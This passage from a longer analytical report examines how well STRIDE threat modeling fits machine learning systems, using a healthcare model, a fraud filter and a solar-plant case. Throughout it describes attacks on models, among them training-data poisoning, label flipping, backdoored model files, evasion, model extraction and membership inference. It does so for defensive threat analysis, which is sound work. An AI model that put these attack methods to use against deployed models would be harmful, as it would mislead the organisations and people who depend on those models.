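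Their diagram also separates things that the registry combines. An outside repository that supplies the model is an external entity, a deployment process fetches new versions, a data store holds them, and the running model is a separate process. The healthcare system would then have a data store for the model files and a process that loads one of them and makes predictions. The expert suggested a slightly different split, between current and old models, which could still leave the deployed model as a data store.

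A team could also keep the registry as it is and ask the two missing questions. STRIDE-per-element saves time by using a table of which threats to check for each type of element, instead of checking all six every time, and teams have changed this table before. *Final Architecture Specification of security, privacy, and incentive mechanisms* (2009) describes a project whose analysts found the standard assignments unsuitable. They considered spoofing for data flows because the same process needed different protection depending on the flow. Two extra questions take little time for an unfamiliar element such as a model. But the analysts have to notice that the table is a poor fit, which they wouldn't need to do if the diagram were accurate.

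### Where to put the boundaries

The placement of boundaries also determines what analysts examine. Jaal and Bahsi leave out flows that stay within one boundary and elements that interact with nothing outside their own boundary. This shortens the work, but the result depends on a judgement about trust that the team makes before looking for threats.

In the healthcare system, the model moves twice before anyone uses it, first from training to tuning and then from tuning to the registry. The second transfer crosses a boundary, so Jaal examines it and finds that an attacker could steal the model on the way or replace it with a malicious one. Nobody examines the first transfer because it stays inside the development boundary, but an attacker who could reach the model there might also steal or replace it.

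By Jaal and Bahsi's own reasoning, a boundary should run between training and tuning. They separate the two in the diagram partly because different teams with different infrastructure may do the work, and they don't trust the labelled data on its way to training because different teams may handle it. Yet they assume that organisational procedures can protect the first transfer. The thesis's other justification is that the two processes face the same threats according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but this doesn't show that either team can trust what it receives from the other.

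If the diagram had a boundary between training and tuning, the team would also use the table to check the transfer for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. They might then discover that the model passes through a shared folder that half the department can edit.

Hernan and colleagues discuss this problem for an ordinary database. They write that a strict theorist might see no need to examine a flow entirely within a trust boundary, while a practitioner might reply that anything can fail. They sympathize with both and advise giving the internal flow lower priority without ignoring it. The modeler may have wrongly assumed that both ends are on one machine, or the system may change later. Both risks are realistic for a model that moves between teams, so their compromise suits the healthcare system better than leaving the flow out.

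### Training data from a trusted source

Marshall and colleagues advise teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), Shostack treats this as a matter of tracking all the boundaries. He restates Microsoft's question "are you training from user-supplied inputs?" as whether the team has drawn a diagram that includes its training data.

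Shostack is right about the drawing. If a company trains on data from a website, the website is an external entity, and the flow from it crosses a trust boundary, which by Hernan and colleagues' definition means the company already doesn't trust what is on the other side.

However, Marshall and colleagues give an example in which drawing the boundary would not be enough. A company trains its models on oil futures data from a well-known, trusted website, and an attacker breaks into the website and changes the data. Even if the company had drawn the boundary correctly, verified the website's identity and encrypted the connection, it would still have received false data from the real website. Marshall and colleagues therefore want teams to be able to detect malicious entries, trace them to their origin and go back to an earlier version of the model. Adding a boundary to the diagram wouldn't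 lead a team to consider these needs, because they concern what happens after data has crossed it.

In the healthcare case, Jaal and Bahsi draw a boundary around data engineering, as Shostack would recommend, and find data poisoning there. But their examples mostly involve an attacker who intercepts the training data or breaks into the process. They pay less attention to false records that arrive through the proper channel. They also draw data engineering as a single process, which they acknowledge leaves out the human experts who may label the data, any of whom could introduce errors on purpose.

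A better diagram can show part of this problem. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* includes three sketches that are almost identical except for the source of the training data. One shows racist messages from Twitter reaching Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, without any check on the quality of the data. Shostack thinks the sketch is probably inaccurate about how Microsoft retrained the bot, but a reader can see at once that the check is missing. The diagram can't show how well such a check would work.

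### Training, operating or calling a model

The right drawing also depends on who trains and runs the model. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes between companies that train their own language model, those that operate a model somebody else trained, and those that call a model on a provider's computers. Each arrangement puts different parts of the system under the company's control.

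| Arrangement | How to draw it | Examples of threats to consider |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains the model | Training data and model files as data stores, training and the running model as processes | Poisoned training data, theft of the model between training and use |
| The company operates a downloaded model | The source as an external entity, the downloaded file as a data store, the running model as a process | A false or altered download, excessive rights for the running model |
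| The company calls a provider's model | The provider as an external entity, with queries and answers crossing a trust boundary | A false provider, stolen access keys, confidential data in the queries |

The main diagram in *PHANTOM-B* shows the middle arrangement. Model weights come from Hugging Face, a public repository, and a separate program runs them behind the product's front end. Shostack applies his list of threats for language models only to the front end and the running model, but he applies ordinary STRIDE to the whole system.

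Nagaraja and Bahsi started from a design that called a provider's language model over the network, but they replaced that model with a downloaded one to keep patient data on their own infrastructure. They write that if they had kept the original design, they would have drawn the model as an entity, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. An entity is the correct symbol for the provider's model because the healthcare company can't change or inspect the provider's server.

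Yet the short list for entities can mislead a company that depends on the model's answers. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave the poisoning of training data to service agreements with the model's supplier, since they don't control the training. An agreement may give the hospital someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't make a poisoned model's advice any safer for patients. The team therefore needs to ask what happens if the answers are wrong even though they come from the real provider and nobody has altered them on the way. Shostack similarly says that companies that call a model can't change its training data, but they can consider the risk of poisoning when they choose which model to use.

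## Do the STRIDE categories lead an analyst to attacks on models?

An analyst who draws a running model as a process has to ask about all six STRIDE threat types. Analysts who already know the attacks on machine learning can usually find a category for each attack, but it is much less clear that going through the categories would lead them to attacks they didn't know.

### Filing an attack and discovering one

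Filing a known attack means choosing the category it belongs to, while discovery means starting with a category and a part of the system and arriving at an attack the analyst did not have in mind. Anyone who has read about membership inference can quickly file it under information disclosure. But an analyst who doesn't know about it and asks what a fraud filter might disclose may list only theft of the parameter file and interception of the scores.

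Practitioners use STRIDE both to find threats and to classify them. According to Packt's *STRIDE*, a chapter of Shostack's 2014 book on threat modeling, STRIDE's inventors wanted to help developers identify the kinds of attack that software tends to experience. In Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007), Shostack describes using the chart to teach people how to get from a diagram to a set of threats. But in the other 2007 Microsoft post, on how STRIDE relates to threat modeling, the team identifies a threat first and then assigns it to a category, which helps them work out how to mitigate it.

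Being able to classify known attacks under the STRIDE categories is poor evidence that the categories help an analyst find new ones. Broad categories make classification easier, but the more attacks a category covers, the less it helps an analyst think of any particular one.

### The Husky AI exercise

In 2020 Johann Rehberger, a security specialist who tests systems by attacking them, analysed Husky AI, an image classifier he had built to recognise huskies. He describes the exercise in *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He drew the system in Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, a general-purpose program that proposes threats for each component, and it generated 96 threats. He found the list repetitive but useful for issues he might otherwise have overlooked. He used STRIDE to brainstorm, and he recommends trying to find at least one threat in each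 category for every asset. He then selected nine threats to turn into attacks.

Three of the nine exploit what the model has learned. All three are perturbation attacks: trying many images until the classifier gets one wrong, generating such images more cleverly, and altering an existing picture until the classifier mislabels it. Two others require ordinary file access but do harm specific to machine learning, by changing the training images on disk or putting a backdoor in the model file. The remaining four would be much the same in any software project. An attacker could copy the model file, deny having changed it, compromise a third-party library, or hide a key logger in the notebook file that holds the development code.

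Rehberger could easily file most attacks on machine learning under STRIDE. The exception was perturbation, which he calls spoofing in the main text, because the attacker tries to trick the algorithm, but lists as tampering in the appendix. Neither label suggests a control that would work. The usual defense against spoofing is authentication, but knowing who sent a picture doesn't tell you whether it will mislead the model. The usual defense against tampering is to check that nobody changed the data on the way, but the picture would pass because it arrives exactly as the attacker made it. Rehberger suggests limiting how many images someone can submit, which follows from how the attack works and not from either category.

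The exercise is good evidence that known attacks on models can be sorted into the STRIDE categories, but weak evidence that the categories lead an analyst to those attacks, because Rehberger seems to have started from attacks he knew and looked for categories to put them in. He refers readers to a Microsoft list of such attacks, and he doesn't report whether any of the tool's 96 proposals concerned wrong predictions.

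He also left membership inference for later, and the nine don't include copying the model through queries. These choices were reasonable for Husky AI because the training images were public and he would have published the model's parameters if GitHub's upload limit had allowed it. A company with a model trained on customer records couldn't safely make the same choices.

### Microsoft's list of eleven attacks

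Rehberger recommends the list in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard. The list contains eleven attacks and six failures that no attacker causes. One column shows whether each attack violates the traditional technological notion of access or authorisation. Marshall and colleagues based Microsoft's threat modeling guidance on the same list and added the nearest conventional parallels.

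| Attack | What the attacker does | Violates traditional access? | Nearest parallel according to Marshall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Alters a query to get a desired answer | No | Elevation of privilege or denial of service |
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training of the model | No | A compromised host or denial of service |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features through queries | No | Information disclosure |
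| Membership inference | Finds out if a record was in the training data | No | A privacy issue |
| Model stealing | Copies the model through queries | No | Tampering and information disclosure, with a question mark |
| Reprogramming | Makes the model do a task its creator never intended | No | Abuse of a service |
| Physical adversarial example | Misleads the model with a real object | No | Elevation of privilege or remote code execution |
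| Malicious provider | Recovers a customer's training data | Yes | Information disclosure |
| Supply chain attack | Compromises a model that others download | Yes | Compromised third-party software |
| Backdoor | Supplies a model with a hidden trigger | Yes | Compromised third-party software or updates |
| Software exploit | Uses a conventional bug in a library | Yes | A compromised library or a web server flaw |

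Siva Kumar and colleagues answer "No" for seven attacks because the attacker needs no special privileges. In a perturbation attack, for instance, the attacker prepares the altered image offline, then submits it like any other user. The people who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay needed only Twitter accounts.

The column is not fully reliable, because the same attack can take different routes. Poisoning gets a "No", which is right for Tay, but an attacker would have to break into the machine that stores the images to poison Husky AI. Some of the "Yes" answers are doubtful too. In their detailed notes, Siva Kumar and colleagues describe the malicious provider as a trusted party that misuses its access, and add that, depending on the contract, there may be no authorisation problem. A team therefore has to work out the answer for its own system.

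They also noticed that software developers and lawyers, when shown a failure of machine learning, often matched it to a traditional attack such as data exfiltration. This can be misleading because an engineer who thinks of model stealing as exfiltration may watch for a file leaving the network, when the attacker receives only ordinary predictions.

### The X-ray dispute

Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrate perturbation with an X-ray. An attacker adds noise to the image, which changes the model's prediction from normal to abnormal. They think the attacker needs no special privileges to do this.

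Shostack disagreed in his 2020 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog. In the system he sketched, the X-rays are in a clinical image store. An attacker who obtains an image can add noise to it, but needs write permission to put it back in the store. He considers this tampering, a traditional misuse, and thinks a diagram showing the attacker's location would have made the example clearer.

He is right about that system, and a conventional analysis would protect it quite well. A team that asks about tampering will restrict who can write to the image store, which stops an X-ray with added noise as effectively as a crude forgery, even if nobody on the team has heard of perturbation.

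Now suppose that clinics upload X-rays to an insurer, whose model decides which scans justify a treatment. A dishonest clinic can add the noise before uploading, without changing anything the insurer holds. The insurer could still call this tampering, but restricting uploads to authorised users wouldn't stop the clinic, which already has permission to submit images. The two sides of the dispute had different systems in mind, and ignorance of perturbation is a serious problem only in the insurer's.

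Shostack conceded in the same post that he would not generally expect analysts to find perturbation attacks through a STRIDE-centred analysis unless they had special training. He left open whether to treat the new attacks as subsets of STRIDE or create a new model for them. He later chose a separate list, *PHANTOM-B*, for language models.

### An attacker with an ordinary account

The categories are hardest to apply when the attacker is a legitimate user who intercepts nothing. Suppose the dishonest shop from the fraud example signs in to filter B under its own name and sends only queries that its contract allows. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* defines tampering as "changing data without authorization", information disclosure as "seeing data without permission" and elevation of privilege as "having permissions I shouldn't have". Half of the six definitions therefore require the attacker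 to lack a permission, but the shop has every permission it needs.

An attacker might begin with evasion, splitting a fraudulent purchase into smaller payments and choosing amounts that the filter scores as honest. Rehberger, Jaal and Bahsi, and Marshall and colleagues together place evasion in four of the six STRIDE categories. Each of these categories fits some systems, but not the shop.

Spoofing is an accurate label when the model itself checks identity. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention researchers who designed glasses that fool face recognition, and someone who wears them to pass as another person is spoofing. The shop uses its real name, so it is not spoofing anyone. If an analyst called its fraudulent payment spoofing because it was passed off as honest, any lie would count as spoofing, and authentication would not stop the payment.

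"Tampering" is accurate when the attacker changes somebody else's data, as in Shostack's hospital example or Jaal and Bahsi's intercepted patient readings. It doesn't fit the shop, which writes its own payment requests.

Marshall and colleagues compare targeted evasion to elevation of privilege, reasoning that the attacker now controls the model. But in the same guidance they write that the result isn't necessarily an access violation or elevation of privilege. The comparison works if the model's answer grants rights, such as entry to a building. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats* describes elevation of privilege as gaining enough access to compromise or destroy the entire system, while the shop gets only a few wrong scores.

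Marshall and colleagues classify random misclassification as denial of service. They also imagine trolls using certain words until a model bans innocent users whose names match those words, which denies service to those users. But Filter B keeps serving everyone while the shop deceives it.

Model extraction fits information disclosure best, because the shop obtains something the company meant to keep secret. But the company intends the shop to see each score it receives, and the secret leaks only through all the scores together. A definition based on permission to see data doesn't easily cover a secret assembled from permitted answers. Marshall and colleagues also seem unsure. Their parallel includes "read-only tampering", which is a contradiction if tampering means changing data.

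Considering denial of service could help against extraction by accident, since a team worried about floods of traffic may limit the number of queries. But the limit would have to be strict. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers copied a credit risk model with 1,150 queries in ten minutes, or about two per second, which is too few to count as a flood. Spoofing becomes relevant only if the shop opens accounts under false names to get around the limit.

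Membership inference also gives the shop information it shouldn't have, so information disclosure describes the result. But Marshall and colleagues call it a privacy issue rather than a security issue, because the attacker learns that a record was in the training data without seeing the data itself. A security team that followed this classification could find the threat and then leave the response to someone else. The privacy method LINDDUN has a closer category, detectability, which covers finding out whether a record exists. Tampering, denial of service and elevation of privilege don't apply, since the shop changes nothing, leaves the service running and gains no rights.

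Repudiation fits all three attacks poorly. The company can prove from its logs that the shop sent the queries, but the shop does not need to deny sending them, because it can say that it was testing its checkout page.

### What the questions bring to mind

Evasion partly fits four STRIDE categories, which could give an analyst four chances to think of it, but each category also has an easier answer. Spoofing suggests a stolen password, tampering an altered record, elevation of privilege a hijacked administrator account, and denial of service a flood of traffic. An analyst who has written these down may reasonably feel that the questions have been useful and go on to the next element without considering evasion.

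A case in *SecMLOps* (2026), which proposes a way of building security into machine learning projects, suggests that the ideas missing from STRIDE come from machine learning specialists. A team applied ordinary STRIDE to a system that detects pedestrians in images, and its analysis covers adversarial examples, poisoning, extraction and membership inference. But the team included a data scientist whose job was to identify vulnerabilities specific to machine learning. The team decided to train the model on adversarial examples after the data scientist demonstrated an attack on it.

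Even with this help, the categories steered part of the analysis towards conventional threats. Under information disclosure, the team treats model stealing and membership inference as possible results of a leak from the system's data stores or processes. It proposes encryption and access controls to protect confidentiality. These measures help against break-ins but, as with filter B, not against a customer with a valid account.

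Redefining the categories doesn't guarantee better coverage either. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, adapt all six to AI systems, so that tampering becomes data or model poisoning and information disclosure becomes model inversion. Their table of categories includes neither evasion nor extraction (model stealing). They recommend a tool for testing evasion and mention model stealing elsewhere in the paper, but an analyst who worked only from the table could miss both attacks.

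STRIDE is not especially good at finding threats in conventional systems, so machine learning may worsen an existing weakness rather than create a new one. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students analyse a newspaper publisher's online system in teams. The students overlooked 64 to 69% of the threats, although results varied widely and one team found 53 threats and missed only two. Information disclosure, the category that best fits extraction and membership inference, was one of the two categories with the most overlooked threats.

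Besides the six category names, these students also had threat trees, the checklists of specific attacks. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in the checklists. An analyst who applies conventional trees to a trained model will find no entry for evasion. However, the students were beginners, and experienced analysts might do better.

Shostack's own experience supports a more favourable view. He writes on the Shostack + Friends Blog that he misses threats when he works without a structure, because he tends to think of recent or fun attacks. He uses STRIDE-per-element to correct for this. Packt's *Finding Threats*, also from his 2014 book, recommends attack libraries for newcomers and describes STRIDE as more useful to people with experience. Both remarks make sense if a category mainly reminds analysts of attacks they already know. A specialist in adversarial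 machine learning who asks about information disclosure at every arrow may well remember membership inference at a place they would otherwise have skipped, but a web developer who asks the same question may not know the attack.

### Harm done with permission

Beyer criticises STRIDE because its categories leave out who is acting and whether anyone authorised the action. He is writing about organisations that spread authority across staff, contractors and cloud services, not about machine learning. In such organisations, an administrator can release software with a backdoor without exceeding any formal permission. In his view, most established methods treat a system as behaving correctly if every permission check passes. Trike has the same gap because it derives threats from a table of what each person may do.

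Systems without machine learning are therefore also open to attacks through authorised use, but a model lets many more people carry them out. A company can vet its few administrators or require two of them to approve each release. Neither is practical with thousands of shops, any of which could attack the filter from an ordinary account.

Beyer wants analysts to ask "what can this actor cause?" as well as whether an action can succeed. With filter B, a shop can repeatedly get scores for any payments it invents and keep the results. An analyst who writes this down has nearly described model extraction and is close to describing evasion, because the shop can keep adjusting a payment until its score is low enough. Membership inference is still missing, because a list of what the shop may do doesn't show that a score can depend on whether the payment was in the training data.

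## What do the security properties behind STRIDE mean for a model?

Every STRIDE threat violates a security property, so whether an attack fits a category depends on how analysts define that property. The dishonest shop writes only its own payment requests, so its evasion isn't tampering in the ordinary sense. But if integrity meant that filter B keeps giving sound scores even when someone tries to mislead it, the evasion would violate integrity, and an analyst could classify it as tampering.

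Several researchers have redefined the properties in this way. The old meanings work well for data with little change, but models need new ones. Some of the proposed definitions are too strict to achieve or too broad to be useful.

### Ordinary meanings and meanings for models

Marchal and colleagues define three properties for information systems in general and then again for machine learning models.

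| Property | Ordinary meaning | Meaning for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only authorised parties can read the asset | Outsiders can't access the model, and its predictions don't reveal how it decides or what its training data contained |
| Integrity | The asset is unchanged from its original state | The model keeps its expected behaviour and quality under any conditions, including attack |
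| Availability | The asset is accessible when needed | The model gives accurate predictions, like those seen in testing, and gives them on time |

If nobody has changed filter B's parameter file, the file has integrity in the ordinary sense, and the company can confirm this by comparing it with a trusted copy. The shop's evasion violates integrity in the new sense because it makes the filter score a fraudulent payment as honest without changing the file. Model extraction and membership inference similarly violate confidentiality in the new sense, even though nobody gains access to the file. An analyst can therefore classify all three attacks without falsely claiming that the shop lacked a permission.

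The price is that nobody can confirm the new integrity by comparing two files, and no test can cover "any conditions".

The new meanings of integrity and availability also overlap, because both require good predictions. Evasion makes a prediction inaccurate, so it should violate both, but Marchal and colleagues list it only under integrity. They list poisoning under both. Perhaps they reason that evasion spoils a few chosen predictions while poisoning can ruin the model for everyone, but their definitions don't include this distinction. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, treats integrity and availability as a single risk area because the two overlap more in systems that depend on data.

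### From assets to threats in STRIDE-AI

Mauri and Damiani (2021), in *STRIDE-AI*, redefined all six properties and built a method around them. They extended it a year later in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz gave their 2026 method the same name.)

The team starts by listing assets at every stage of the model's life, from the first requirements to maintenance after deployment. Besides data and models, the list covers people, processes, tools and artefacts such as the model's architecture. The data assets include the validation set, labelled records that developers use to check a model's progress during training.

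The next step is Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which engineers first used for military equipment and later for aircraft and cars. The people responsible for each asset write down what it should and must not do. The validation set, for example, helps developers decide when to stop training. If the error on these records rises too much, the model has probably begun to overfit. The team then looks for defects that would prevent the asset from doing its job. Changing even one validation record may falsely raise the error and end the training too early.

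Security analysts match each failure to the properties it violates, and each property to its STRIDE threat. For the validation set, the violated properties are integrity and availability, so the threats are tampering and denial of service. The analysts then work with the developers to find out how an attacker could carry out each threat.

This order of work can help a team discover attacks. The phrase "tampering with a data store" doesn't indicate that one validation record might matter so much. Someone who asks what the records are for could work it out, but only if they know how developers use validation data. Mauri and Damiani also consider a complete list of failures infeasible at the first attempt, and they want teams to update the list as research advances.

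### Six redefined properties

| Property | Threat | Mauri and Damiani's definition, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Spoofing | Others can verify that an output came from the model |
| Integrity | Tampering | Unauthorised third parties can't change or add to information used or generated during the model's life cycle |
| Non-repudiation | Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model generated its output |
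| Confidentiality | Information disclosure | Using the model exposes nothing except its input and output |
| Availability | Denial of service | The model computes useful outputs that differ clearly from random noise |
| Authorisation | Elevation of privilege | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive the outputs |

Some of these definitions are narrower than the originals. An employee who changes filter B's settings and then denies it has repudiated an action in the ordinary sense, but the new definition of non-repudiation covers only the model's output. The new definition of authorisation leaves out an attacker who takes over the filter's server to reach other systems. Mauri and Damiani also assign authenticity to raw data, which no model has generated, so they must be using the ordinary meaning there.

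The shop's evasion doesn't clearly violate any of the six properties. The shop has permission to submit payments and doesn't change anyone else's data. The score comes from filter B, and nobody denies it. Availability comes closest, but one low score for a carefully chosen payment doesn't make the filter's output resemble noise. Mauri and Damiani add that an authentic output should deserve some confidence, and a misleading score might violate that requirement. But authenticity would then concern whether the answer is right as well as where it came from.

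They still include evasion among the known attacks on deployed models. They assign these models all six properties, and therefore all six threats. An analyst gets the same six threats from ordinary STRIDE by drawing the model as a process.

### When is a training set confidential?

The table's definition of confidentiality fails to rule out membership inference. The shop sees only its input and the filter's output, as the definition allows, and still learns about the training data. Mauri and Damiani address this with a more formal definition for training sets.

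Let *DS* be the set of all possible records, and let *S* be the sample that the company has collected. The training set *f* assigns a category, such as "honest" or "fraudulent", to each record in *S*. Training on *f* produces a model *F*, which assigns a category to any record in *DS*. The definition then compares two models:

A training set *f* is confidential if, for any entry *e* in *f*, an observer of *F*, the model trained on *f*, can infer the same information about *e* as an observer of *F′*, the model trained on *f* with *e* replaced by a random entry.

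The comparison permits the model to reveal general patterns. If fraudsters often use new cards to order goods from abroad, *F′* will reflect this too, and an observer can apply the pattern to a customer whose record the company never had. A definition that prohibited such inferences could not be met in general. Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that a database can't in general guarantee that people will learn nothing new about an individual from it. Dwork proposed instead measuring the added risk to a person from being in the database. Mauri and Damiani cited this work in 2021 and called their own property an achievable goal.

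Their example of a model that fails is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new record the category of the most similar training record, so the answer to a single query can depend on one customer's record. Suppose the training set contains honest payments of €40 and €60 and a fraudulent payment of €900. The model classifies a new payment of €850 as fraudulent because €900 is the closest amount. If a random honest payment of €30 replaces the €900 record, the closest amount becomes €60 and the model classifies the same payment as honest.

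If "the same information" is taken literally, almost no model can meet the requirement. An observer who already knows every record except *e* could learn something about *e* from the output if replacing *e* changed the probability of any output. Each possible output must therefore be equally likely from both models.

Now suppose the company wants this guarantee for any records it might collect. Replacing any one record with a random entry must then make no difference to the model. The company could therefore replace every record, one at a time, without changing how the model behaves. The final model would be trained entirely on random entries and still behave exactly like the original, which means the original has learned nothing from the customers.

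A particular training set can still pass the test if the model is crude enough. Suppose a model gives every payment the most common label in its training data. If 990 of 1,000 training payments are legitimate, replacing any single payment doesn't change the model's answers. But if 501 of 1,001 are legitimate, replacing one of those with a fraudulent payment changes every answer. A filter that returns precise scores would be much less likely to pass, since replacing almost any record could shift some score slightly.

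### Limiting the leak with differential privacy

Differential privacy avoids this problem by allowing a small difference between the two models. The version in Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon*, makes the same comparison as Mauri and Damiani, between two datasets of equal size that differ in one record. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair *D* and *D′* and every set *O* of possible outputs:

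Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*]

With ε = 0, the two probabilities must be equal, which is the strict reading of Mauri and Damiani's definition. With ε = 0.1, one can exceed the other by up to about 10.5%. This small allowance makes learning possible because it accumulates across records, so the model can depend heavily on the customers as a group but very little on any one of them. If the company replaces 1,000 records one after another, the bound grows to e<sup>100</sup>, which is large enough for the outputs to be completely different.

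For example, the payments company might publish what share of 10,000 past payments were fraudulent. Changing one record moves this share by at most 0.01 percentage points. Hsu and colleagues describe a standard method that adds random noise in proportion to this maximum change divided by ε. With ε = 0.1, the noise averages about 0.1 percentage points, so the published share is still useful. As ε approaches zero, the noise grows without limit.

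The guarantee can also be almost meaningless if ε is large. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular record was in the training data. According to a formula in *Differential Privacy: What is all the noise about?* (2022), seeing the output can raise this estimate to at most 52.5% with ε = 0.1, 73% with ε = 1, and 99.9% with ε = 7. Hsu and colleagues found that researchers had used values of ε from 0.01 to 7, often without explaining why.

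Developers with plenty of data can get closer to the strict definition. *Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) proves that any problem a model can learn under differential privacy can be learned with a value of ε that shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. But ε never reaches zero, so a useful model will nearly always disclose a little about its training records. STRIDE's table has only a yes or no for information disclosure, so the team has to decide separately how much disclosure to accept.

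### The solar plant

Mauri and Damiani tried their method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. The energy company Light-source owns the data, and a separate platform called TOREADOR trains and runs the model. Sensors at each station send readings such as voltage and power to a data logger, a networked card that digitally signs them. Light-source receives the readings, labels those intended for training and streams them to TOREADOR. Once the model is in use, its predictions go back to Light-source, where staff plan maintenance with them.

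The relevant properties for the stream of training data are authenticity and integrity, so the analysts draw one threat tree for spoofing and another for tampering. The spoofing tree is conventional, with an attacker posing as one platform to the other, perhaps after stealing a password.

The tampering tree has two main branches. An attacker could inject readings that didn't come from Light-source, or flip the labels on genuine readings. The analysts delete the first branch because an injected reading would lack a data logger's signature. They keep the second because Light-source adds the labels after the logger has signed the readings.

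Suppose an inverter, the device that converts the panels' current for the grid, breaks down in June. Light-source labels the inverter's readings from the preceding days as signs of failure, and an intruder on Light-source's platform changes the labels to "normal". The signatures remain valid because they cover only the readings. The model learns to ignore the pattern that should have prompted a repair.

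A second signature, covering each reading together with its label, would expose any later change, but not a false label assigned by the labeler. The logger's signature has a similar limit, since someone who interferes with a sensor can get a false reading signed. Deleting the first branch is therefore reasonable only for data injected after the logger, and the team still has to decide whether to trust the sensors.

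NIST's taxonomy also separates control over labels from control over the rest of the training data. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can add training samples but can't choose their labels. The solar plant has the opposite weakness, because its signatures protect the readings but not the labels.

Somebody changed data they had no right to change, which is ordinary tampering, so the existing definition of integrity covers it. The analysts found the weakness because they knew that a model learns from labels and checked at what point Light-source added them.

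### Is a wrong answer a denial of service?

Mauri and Damiani also consider an attack on the trained model, which they score as a medium risk with DREAD, like the other two threats. Someone with remote access to the platform could force the model to run on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor, which would double its response time and make its predictions out of date. They call this tampering, presumably because the attacker changes how the model runs. NIST's taxonomy puts energy-latency attacks, which can slow a model down through queries alone, under availability. That seems the better category for an attack whose main effect is delay, but Mauri and Damiani's definition of availability concerns the quality of the output and doesn't mention time.

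*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) makes a similar change, requiring the quality of a system's reasoning to stay above a usable threshold. But that threshold can vary widely. Suppose filter B's accuracy falls from 95% to 70% on a test with equal numbers of honest and fraudulent payments, where guessing would give 50%. The filter still meets the definition in Mauri and Damiani's table because its answers differ clearly from noise, but it fails the one from Marchal and colleagues because its predictions no longer match those seen in testing. Mauri and Damiani also write that the model's learned boundary between categories should be "essentially correct", a stricter standard than their table's that the filter may or may not meet.

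The fall may have happened because fraudsters changed their habits after the company trained the model, not because anyone attacked it. At another company, poisoned training data might cause the same fall. Under the broader definitions, an analyst would record denial of service in both cases, although the companies need different remedies. The first should retrain its model on recent payments, but the second may repeat the damage if it retrains without removing the poisoned records.

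Ordinary availability doesn't distinguish attacks from accidents either. A flood of traffic and a power cut can both take a website offline, and Marchal and colleagues count power failures among the possible origins of a threat. Availability describes the system's state, so analysts have to establish the cause separately. NIST specifies intent by defining an attack on availability as "deliberate interference". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) likewise reserves the term "AI security" for protection against intentional attacks.

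But the redefinition makes the cause harder to establish. Every model gives some wrong answers in normal use, so a wrong answer is a less clear sign than an outage that something has gone wrong. If poor answers count as lost availability, denial of service can include evasion, poisoning, outdated training data and a badly written specification. Mauri and Damiani do assign denial of service to a project's requirements, although they report no direct attacks on requirements, only legal liabilities from defective ones.

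This breadth comes partly from FMEA, which covers failures whatever their cause. It can be an advantage, because a team that starts with the failure can then ask who might cause it on purpose. For example, biased data usually looks like an honest mistake, but Mauri and Damiani cite reports of companies that released biased data in the hope that competitors would train models on it. The team needs to ask about attackers explicitly, because knowing which property was violated doesn't tell them whether there is one.

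A narrower definition of availability would separate wrong answers from missing or late ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) puts incorrect responses under integrity and uses availability to mean that a system keeps running, without degradation, for its legitimate users. The meaning in *AI Integrity* (2026), reliable service with minimal downtime, is even closer to the ordinary one.

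Some poor answers would still count as availability failures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an overloaded generative system may switch to a smaller model or stop retrieving documents without notice. Users then get worse answers instead of an error message. An attacker who floods such a system with queries has denied other users the service they were promised, even though it never goes offline. The same work recommends a service agreement that specifies the minimum model and whether document retrieval must be available. It also recommends that the system fail visibly rather than degrade silently. The operator can then check availability from the system's logs without judging whether each answer was correct.

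## Where does the missing knowledge of attacks come from?

Diagrams, threat categories and redefined security properties all work better for an analyst who already knows how models fail. Few security analysts knew this in 2022, which was Marchal and colleagues' main objection to using generic frameworks for machine learning. Analysts can now look up many attacks in public catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS, which has more than tripled its number of techniques since 2021. It is much less clear how many analysts have learned to use these catalogues, and the catalogues don't show which attacks a particular team's system allows.

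### Knowledge built up over decades

For conventional systems, decades of records of real attacks partly make up for what an individual analyst doesn't know. Marchal and colleagues write that information about known vulnerabilities, attacks and controls is often "baked into" frameworks such as STRIDE. Machine learning had no comparable record in 2022. Researchers had demonstrated many attacks on models but were still discovering new ones, and little security knowledge had been documented.

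Knowledge of specific attacks is in the material around STRIDE more than in STRIDE itself. Analysts find these attacks in the threat trees that Microsoft published with STRIDE, in tools that propose threats, and in general attack libraries. This makes the objection easier to answer, because someone can write similar lists of attacks on machine learning systems without changing the framework.

Lists can't replace all expertise, though. In 2022, Marchal and colleagues reviewed several existing lists and questionnaires for machine learning. They found little consistency between them and thought that using them took significant knowledge of machine learning security. For example, a 2021 study by the EU agency ENISA drew on more than 200 documents and recommended 37 controls, but left developers to pick the ones that suited their system.

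### What surveys of practitioners found

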